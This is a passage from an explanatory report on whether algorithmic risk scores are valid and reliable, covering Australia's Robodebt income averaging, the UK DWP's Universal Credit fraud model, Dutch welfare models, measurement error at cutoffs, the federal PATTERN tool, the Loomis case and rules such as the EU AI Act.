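The example resembles the case of Deanna Amato, who worked full-time for the first half of a financial year, then became a student and claimed a student benefit. The software averaged her wages over the whole year. Her 2019 test case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful.

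Few recipients had the steady income that averaging requires. Peter Whiteford, who analyzed government data for the Royal Commission into the scheme, summarizes the results on the policy site Austaxpolicy. Among people with earnings, income was stable over the year for under 3 percent of those on youth payments, about 5 percent of those on the main unemployment payment and between 5 and 10 percent of those on parenting payments. More than 80 percent of those with variable incomes had periods when their fortnightly income was over A$200 above or below their average.

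The department had evidence of the problem before the full launch. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes the commission's 2023 finding that, if the full scheme had the same results as a pilot, 60 percent of its planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. Senior staff instead judged success by the number of completed reviews and the savings.

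The scheme also changed who had to supply the evidence. Previously, compliance officers examined the file and could ask employers for details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to show what they had earned up to five years earlier, although nobody had told them to keep the records. The department therefore averaged the incomes of the people it had the least information about. People with several short jobs probably found it hardest to collect old payslips, and their incomes were also the least suitable for averaging.

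According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. These figures count debts that had no proper legal basis. Some of these people may have been overpaid, so the totals don't show how much income averaging overstated what people owed.

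The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal." It knew of people who had died by suicide after the department claimed debts from them, and it found that these deaths had not prompted a substantive review of the scheme. In June 2026, the Federal Court of Australia approved a further A$475 million in compensation in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), on top of an earlier A$112 million settlement. The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone pursued under the scheme.

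Some debts included a 10 percent penalty. According to the commission, internal legal advice seemed to assume that if averaging produced a debt, the recipient must have failed to report a change in income. The department was therefore treating its own calculation error as evidence of misconduct. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) records the commission's view that fraud in the welfare system was minuscule.

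### Incorrect claims as a proxy for fraud

Staff can show that a claim is wrong much more easily than they can tell whether the person lied, misunderstood a question or forgot to report a change. Benefit records therefore contain many more reliable labels for incorrect claims than for fraud.

The DWP has used a machine-learning model since 2021–22 to check requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first regular payment. According to DWP's public description of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, it classifies requests as high risk of fraud or not, and developers trained it on the outcomes of past requests. Coston points out that the outcome was whether the claim contained an inaccuracy.

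Suppose two groups each make 1,000 claims, and 20 claims in each group are fraudulent. Another 30 claims in the first group contain honest mistakes, compared with 80 in the second, perhaps because a disability adds complicated questions to the form. A model that accurately predicts incorrect claims will give the first group an average score of 5 percent and the second 10 percent. Staff who check the claims will find errors at the rates the model predicted. But fraud accounts for 40 percent of the incorrect claims in the first group and only 20 percent in the second.

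The proxy would be much less of a problem if the department said it was looking only for incorrect claims. An incorrect claim costs public money whatever the reason, and a claimant who made an honest mistake may benefit from an early correction. The label "fraud risk" adds an accusation that the data don't support. If reviewers recorded deception and honest mistakes separately, evaluators could use Coston's falsification test to check whether the score predicts deception better than it predicts honest mistakes. They would also need the AUC for each outcome, because the test favors rare outcomes.

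### The DWP's fairness analysis

In February 2024 the department compared how its advances model treated different groups. The campaign group Public Law Project obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the analysis found statistically significant disparities in referrals and outcomes for every characteristic it examined, including age, disability, marital status and nationality.

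When a model scores this many people, even a small difference between groups can be statistically significant. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a campaign report, puts the number at around one million a year. If the model referred 2.0 percent of one group of 500,000 and 2.1 percent of another group of the same size, the difference would be about 3.5 standard errors, which is clearly significant but means only one extra referral per 1,000 people. A difference of several percentage points would be much more serious. Evaluators therefore need the referral rates and the number of correct claims that the model referred in each group.

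The outcome disparities are also hard to interpret. If staff find errors in 30 percent of one group's referrals and 20 percent of another's, the model may be too quick to refer the second group. But the first group's mistakes may also be easier to find, or staff may investigate that group more thoroughly. Even equal rates would show only that the model was equally good at finding incorrect claims, and wouldn't show how many were fraudulent.

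DWP's later assessment, *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025), describes its analysis as experimental and considers the statistical disparities alongside the size of the fraud problem, the safeguards and any delay to payments. Those factors help to decide whether a disparity is justified, but they can't show whether the score measures fraud. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had concluded that the department "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. The IMA, which monitors the rights of European citizens in Britain, looked into concerns about nationality and closed the matter without further action, according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

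### Subjective inputs and fairer models in the Netherlands

Rotterdam scored welfare recipients with a risk model whose inputs included caseworkers' subjective assessments, so testing its reliability would require having a second caseworker assess the same people, as well as rerunning the formula. Subjective inputs can also inflate a model's apparent accuracy. If a caseworker distrusts someone, that opinion may enter the file and make an investigation more likely. Investigators find errors only in the claims they examine, so the recorded outcomes will partly reflect caseworkers' suspicions. A model trained on those outcomes can then learn that the suspicions predict errors, even if people the caseworkers trusted made errors just as often.

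Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model. Developers can reduce a disparity by weighting training cases differently, or by adjusting scores until the model refers each group at a similar rate. In the example with 20 fraudulent claims in each group, equal referral rates would stop the second group from getting extra checks overall because of its honest mistakes. But the model would still rank people within each group by their chance of an incorrect claim, so someone who often makes mistakes could score higher than someone who lies carefully. If later applicants differ from the people in the training data, the disparity can also return or reverse, so a city would need to measure it again on new applicants.

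### Cheaper checks and human decisions

Agencies defend these models partly on cost. If 3 percent of claims are incorrect, 1,000 random checks will find about 30. If a model can pick out a group in which 12 percent are incorrect, the same number of checks will find about 120, so each incorrect claim found costs a quarter as much. Random checks also burden more people whose claims are correct, about 970 instead of 880.

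The argument is sound if the model finds more errors, and the DWP's design allows a direct test. According to the department's description of the advances model, staff receive both high-risk cases and cases from a control group. Comparing the groups' error rates would show how much the model improves error detection. The control group is also useful for training because it includes claims that the model would not have flagged.

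Published figures don't settle the question. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports spending of about £70 million over three years on advanced analytics, with the aim of saving about £6.1 billion by 2030–31. The savings figure is a target for a wider program, not a measured gain from the advances model. In October 2026, a member of Parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, what proportion investigators had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The minister's answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures. The minister said that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", but this doesn't rule out a model sending claims to staff who may then start an investigation.

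The other common defense is that a person makes the final decision. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department was testing a model to choose claims for review and had said staff would make all the decisions. A careful reviewer can prevent a wrong accusation. Mixing in control cases should help, because reviewers then can't assume that every case is suspicious.

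The reviewer sees a claim only after the model has selected it. Suppose a model flags 50 of 1,000 honest claimants in one group and 20 of 1,000 in another. If staff clear all 70, nobody wrongly loses money, but the first group still has two and a half times as many reviews. Measuring only the final decisions would miss this disparity. A review can also delay an advance to someone who has little money.

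Robodebt is evidence that correcting individual decisions may not correct the rule behind them. The tribunal that heard benefit appeals repeatedly rejected income averaging, yet the government kept using it until 2019. A staff whistleblower said officers were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence that people or their employers had already supplied. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended creating a clear way to challenge automated decisions, publishing the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and giving a body the power to audit them. An outside expert could have found the fault from the averaging rule and a few payslips.

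## Deciding whether a tool is good enough for a given use

No level of reliability or accuracy makes a score good enough for every purpose. Its users have to compare the evidence for it with the actions they plan to base on it.

### One score, several uses

The Bureau of Justice Assistance separates "low stakes" uses of risk tools from "high stakes" uses, where someone's liberty is at issue. Low-stakes uses include choosing a prisoner's custody level, programs or type of supervision. High-stakes uses include pretrial release, sentencing, parole and civil commitment. Staff score the tools in much the same way for both, so a program manager and a judge may be looking at the same number.

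Suppose p is the chance that a person will have the outcome, B is the good an action does if they would have had it, and C is the harm it does if they wouldn't. Acting does more good than harm on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means

p > C / (B + C)

In the earlier example of a pretrial tool with an AUC of 0.72, flagged defendants had a 12 percent chance of a violent arrest. If a voluntary job program does ten times as much good for someone who needs it as harm to someone who doesn't, it is worth offering when the chance of need is above 1/11, or 9 percent, so the agency should offer it to everyone flagged. A court that detained the same people would have to think that preventing one violent arrest justifies more than seven unnecessary detentions (0.88/0.12).

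The formula also assumes that the action works and that p is the chance of the outcome people care about. If p is the chance of an arrest, the court needs evidence that arrests track crimes in the defendant's neighborhood. The program manager needs much less evidence, because a person who gets an unnecessary offer can turn it down.

Decisions about services can also have high stakes. When a housing agency has far fewer homes than applicants, scoring one person too high can keep another from getting a home.

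### The standard error of measurement at a cutoff

The standard error of measurement (SEM) is the typical size of the random error in one person's score. Evaluators can calculate it from two figures that studies often publish, the standard deviation of the scores, σ, and the reliability coefficient, ρ, which is the share of the variance that comes from true scores. The rest of the variance, σ² × (1 − ρ), is error, so

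SEM = σ × √(1 − ρ)

With a standard deviation of 2 and a reliability of 0.84, the standard error of measurement (SEM) is 2 × √0.16, or 0.8 points. If errors are normally distributed, 95 percent of them are smaller than 1.96 SEMs, or about 1.6 points. A person who scores 6 therefore has a range of about 4.4 to 7.6. If the agency treats scores below 5 as low, 5 to 6.9 as medium and 7 or more as high, this person gets a medium label, but the range extends into the low and high bands.

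That range is centered slightly too high. Above-average scores are more likely to have been raised by error than lowered, so people's true scores tend to be closer to the average. If the average score is 4, the best estimate for someone who scores 6 is 4 + 0.84 × 2, or about 5.7, and the range is 4.2 to 7.1.

An agency can treat measurement error differently for each decision. Suppose the cutoff is 7. To avoid missing people who need treatment, the agency could offer it to anyone whose range reaches 7, which means a score of about 5.4 or higher. A court that wanted to avoid detaining people by mistake could require the whole range to lie above 7, which means a score of about 8.6 or higher. The person with a 6 would be offered treatment and would not be detained. Agencies can also score people near the cutoff twice and average the results, which lowers the SEM from 0.8 to 0.57 if the scorings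 are independent.

By a common rule of thumb, an intraclass correlation of 0.75 is excellent. On this scale, it implies a range of about 2 points either side of the score. The Bureau of Justice Assistance describes a stricter proposal by Duwe and Rocque, which calls anything below 0.75 poor and reserves "excellent" for 0.95 and above. A correlation of 0.95 implies a range of about 0.9 points either side. The stricter labels are an improvement, but they still don't reflect how many people score close to a cutoff.

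Under PATTERN, the federal prison risk tool, prisoners at minimum or low risk can earn 15 days of credit for every 30 days of programs, while the others earn 10. On the general scale for men, low risk ends at 39 points and medium risk runs from 40 to 54. According to the National Institute of Justice, men's scores at their last assessment had a standard deviation of 22.3. Software calculates the scores from prison records, which may contain mistakes. If those mistakes left the scores with a reliability of 0.95, the standard error of measurement (SEM) would be about 5 points. For a man with a score of 42, a range of two SEMs either side would run from about 32 to 52, which crosses the cutoff between low and medium risk. In a 2026 case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia, a prisoner argued that two points for "history of violence" had kept him out of the low-risk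 level.

The standard error of measurement (SEM) includes only error from sources that varied in the reliability study. An SEM based on internal consistency leaves out differences between raters, and no SEM includes bias.

### Whether a group's rate applies to one person

Even a score with no random error gives only the rate of new offenses among people with that score. In 2007 the psychologists Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke argued that such rates are too imprecise to use for individuals. One of their examples was the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts violent offenders into nine categories. In the fifth, 41 of 116 people, or 35 percent, committed another violent act. Hart and his colleagues reported a 95 percent interval of 27 to 44 percent for the group and 3 to 91 percent for an individual in it. They called the individual results "virtually meaningless".

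Both intervals come from the same formula, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of people and z is 1.96. The critics used n = 116 for the group and n = 1 for the individual.

Imrey and Dawid (2014), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, reply that the second calculation is meaningless because it assumes that 35 percent of a sample of one person reoffended, which is impossible. The formula is also inaccurate for very small samples. With one person and a true risk of 20 percent, the nominal 95 percent interval contains the true value only 80 percent of the time. Changing n changes the precision of the estimate, but it is still an estimate of the group's rate.

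More fundamentally, they argue that these data can't support any interval for individual risk, wide or narrow. Suppose that everybody in one population has a 60 percent chance of reoffending, while in another, 60 percent of people are certain to reoffend and the rest never will. If a researcher picks two people at random from either population, there is a 36 percent chance that both reoffend, a 48 percent chance that only one does, and a 16 percent chance that neither does. A larger sample doesn't help, because the probabilities are the same for both populations at any sample size.

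Observing each person several times would distinguish the two populations, because people in the first would have mixed records and people in the second would have the same result every time. Doctors can do this for migraines or epileptic seizures, but courts can't repeatedly release someone to see how often they reoffend. Imrey and Dawid therefore call the 35 percent an "individualized" risk, meaning the rate of a reference group that resembles the person.

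The critics also objected that the group intervals overlap so much that only three of the nine categories are distinct. Imrey and Dawid fitted a single curve through all nine, using the steady rise in risk from one category to the next, and found five distinct categories. Larger samples would narrow the intervals further. The critics also objected that a person's score may change if someone else does the scoring. Imrey and Dawid answer that the validation data contain the same kind of error, so the 35 percent is already the rate among everyone who received that score, including people whom staff scored wrongly.

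That answer holds only if everyday scoring is about as careful as scoring in the validation study. If trained researchers scored the validation sample and hurried officers score the defendants, the study's rate may not apply. The standard error of measurement (SEM) is still needed, because the rate can be correct for a category as a whole even if many people in it would land in a different category on another day.

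Imrey and Dawid's statistical argument is convincing. If courts required a narrow interval for each individual, they would also have to stop relying on psychiatrists, who can't provide one either. But a judge who reads "35 percent" still can't tell whether the defendant is an average member of the group or someone who will almost certainly never reoffend.

Imrey and Dawid argue that society benefits if courts can separate high-rate groups from low-rate ones, even if nobody can say which individuals this helped. This is a good reason to use scores when allocating supervision or treatment, but a weaker reason to use them for detention, because a person who would never have reoffended bears the whole burden. Imrey and Dawid take no position on whether courts should use the tools, and they list better reasons to doubt them. Some developers used small samples. Two tools can disagree with no objective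 reason to prefer either. A tool can become outdated as crime rates change, and its formula may reflect past discrimination.

### Questions to ask before building a tool

Finding these problems costs less before an agency has paid for a tool. Coston and colleagues propose a five-part protocol of questions for the people involved, including developers, managers, front-line staff and members of the affected community, to consider whether a predictive model is appropriate at all. They object to checklists for confirming that a team has done everything necessary before release, because that wording assumes there will be a release. They illustrate the protocol with a child welfare hotline.

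1. **The decision.** The team describes the decision, its aims and the decisions before and after it. Hotline workers decide whether to investigate a call, and not investigating is the right choice if the child is not at risk.
2. **Construct validity.** The team imagines an oracle that can answer any question about the future, and writes down what it would ask. For the hotline, it might ask whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The team then lists the outcomes in its data and explains how each one differs from the oracle's answer, for which families the difference is largest, and whether the agency's own decision affects the outcome.
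3. **Internal validity.** The team gives evidence that each predictor is plausibly connected to the oracle's answer, such as past findings of neglect or regular care from a grandmother.
4. **External validity.** The team compares the people in the data with the people the tool will score. If a state began to require teachers and sports coaches to report suspected abuse in 2019, calls from before that year would be a poor guide to later ones.
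5. **Trade-offs.** The team states what it expects to gain, such as a summary of records that workers have no time to read, and weighs this against the problems it has found.

The oracle question is the most useful part because it makes the team name the construct before looking at the available data. In the hotline example, the county's records show whether someone called about the child again for every family. But someone can call again about a child who wasn't harmed, and harm may go unreported. Removal from home is a more serious event, but the county can observe it only for families it investigates.

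Coston and colleagues present the protocol as a sketch that they had not yet tried with agencies. A team that wants to build a tool may also answer the protocol's questions in the tool's favor. Coston and colleagues suggest review by an independent board, like those that approve research on human subjects, but warn that reviewers have biases too. Publishing the answers would at least let outsiders challenge particular assumptions.

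### Repairing the tool, changing its target or not using it

If a tool keeps failing the falsification test after the evaluator has collected more data, Coston suggests that developers may need to train a model on a different outcome. If that model passes, the task was probably sound and the first outcome was the wrong one to predict. If no model passes, the task may be unsuitable for prediction.

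Repair makes sense when the fault is in the scoring, the weights or the sample, because the agency still wants to predict the same thing. PATTERN is an example of the limits of repair. In 2022, the attorney general moved the cutoffs on its general scales, which reduced the racial gap in risk levels but did not change the scores. In August 2024, the National Institute of Justice found that the general scales still overpredicted new arrests or returns to prison for Black, Hispanic and Asian people compared with White people.

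In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons also announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to build a measure of reconviction that could replace rearrest as the target. The National Institute of Justice thinks this might reduce some of the racial differences in prediction. Using reconviction could remove arrests that didn't lead to a conviction, but it would still miss crimes that police never discover, and prosecutors' decisions would have more influence on the data.

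An agency should consider not using a tool if the agency has no data on an outcome close to the one it cares about, or if the decision depends on information that a forecast doesn't provide. For example, a forecast of who will suffer without a home doesn't identify who would gain most from one. Some scholars and activists argue for refusal more broadly, because fixing a tool can make an illegitimate system look acceptable. The main argument against refusal is that somebody still has to make the decisions, and people without a tool may be less consistent and no more accurate. The agency therefore needs evidence on its existing decisions as well as on the tool. If it has neither kind of evidence, a limited trial with a fixed end date is easier to defend than full adoption.

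### What the rules require

Legislatures often require a "validated" tool without saying what that means. According to *Fidelity of Risk and Needs Assessments*, a guide to state laws from the National Conference of State Legislatures, most of these laws require validation but few mention repeating it. At least nine states require regular reviews.

The table compares six sets of rules, three American, one European and two voluntary.

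| | Force | Reliability | Predictive accuracy | Construct validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal prison law | Binding | Not mentioned | Required | Not required |
| California's pretrial law | Binding | Mentioned, with no method | Required | Not required |
| *State v. Loomis* | Binding in Wisconsin | Not required | Not required, but judges must get a warning | Not required |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | Consistent performance | "Appropriate" level | Developers must examine their assumptions |
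| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* | Voluntary | Recommended in detail | Recommended if the use is prediction | Recommended |

The U.S. Code requires the attorney general to review, validate and publish the federal prison risk assessment system every year, and to check that it relies on factors that can change in prison. The review must include "statistical validation" and a comparison of reoffending rates among people with the same classification. If the comparison reveals unwarranted disparities, the attorney general must update the system to reduce them as far as possible. These duties do not require the attorney general to check whether a new arrest is a good measure of a new crime.

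The AUCs in the August 2024 review of PATTERN were between 0.745 and 0.776 for people released in fiscal year 2019. The law calls for a review every year, but in January 2026 this was still the newest one on the Federal Bureau of Prisons' public list, *AG Reports on FSA*. The Bureau continues to conduct risk assessments under its May 2026 policy, *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026). GAO found that the Bureau had completed only about 75 percent of initial assessments within the required 28 days.

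A 2019 California law, Senate Bill 36, requires pretrial agencies that use a risk tool to validate the tool at least every three years and publish information about it. They must measure its "accuracy and reliability" in assessing the risk of missed court dates and new offenses, and any disparate effect by gender, race or ethnicity. "Reliability" here probably means dependable prediction, so an agency could comply without checking whether two officers give a defendant the same score. The law refers to new offenses, but agencies can usually count only arrests, charges or convictions.

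Eric Loomis challenged his sentence because the judge had seen his COMPAS scores. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider the scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

The Wisconsin court required written warnings in presentence reports that contain COMPAS scores. The warnings must state, among other things, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than particular individuals, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that its developers did not design it for sentencing. The ruling distinguishes between uses. Judges may consider a score when they set probation conditions or decide whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. But deciding that someone can't is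 very close to deciding to send them to prison, so the distinction may be hard to maintain in practice.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It classes many other tools for assessing the risk of reoffending or eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Developers of high-risk tools must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. They must also examine their assumptions about what their data "are supposed to measure and represent". This comes close to requiring construct validity, but the Act sets no test for it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council both backed a delay to December 2027.

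The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It recommends showing that a system is "valid and reliable" and lists "construct validation" among the things to document. It defines reliability in an engineering sense, as performing as required without failure. A tool could meet that definition even if different officers using it gave the same person different scores.

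The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations published in 2014, set the most demanding requirements. They call for evidence for each intended interpretation and use of a score, so a tool validated for planning treatment would need separate evidence for use in sentencing. They also call for developers to report the standard error of measurement near each cutoff and to estimate how many people would be classified the same way if assessed twice. An agency has to follow the *Standards* only where a law, contract or court adopts them, and it is debatable whether a model that processes only government records counts as a test.
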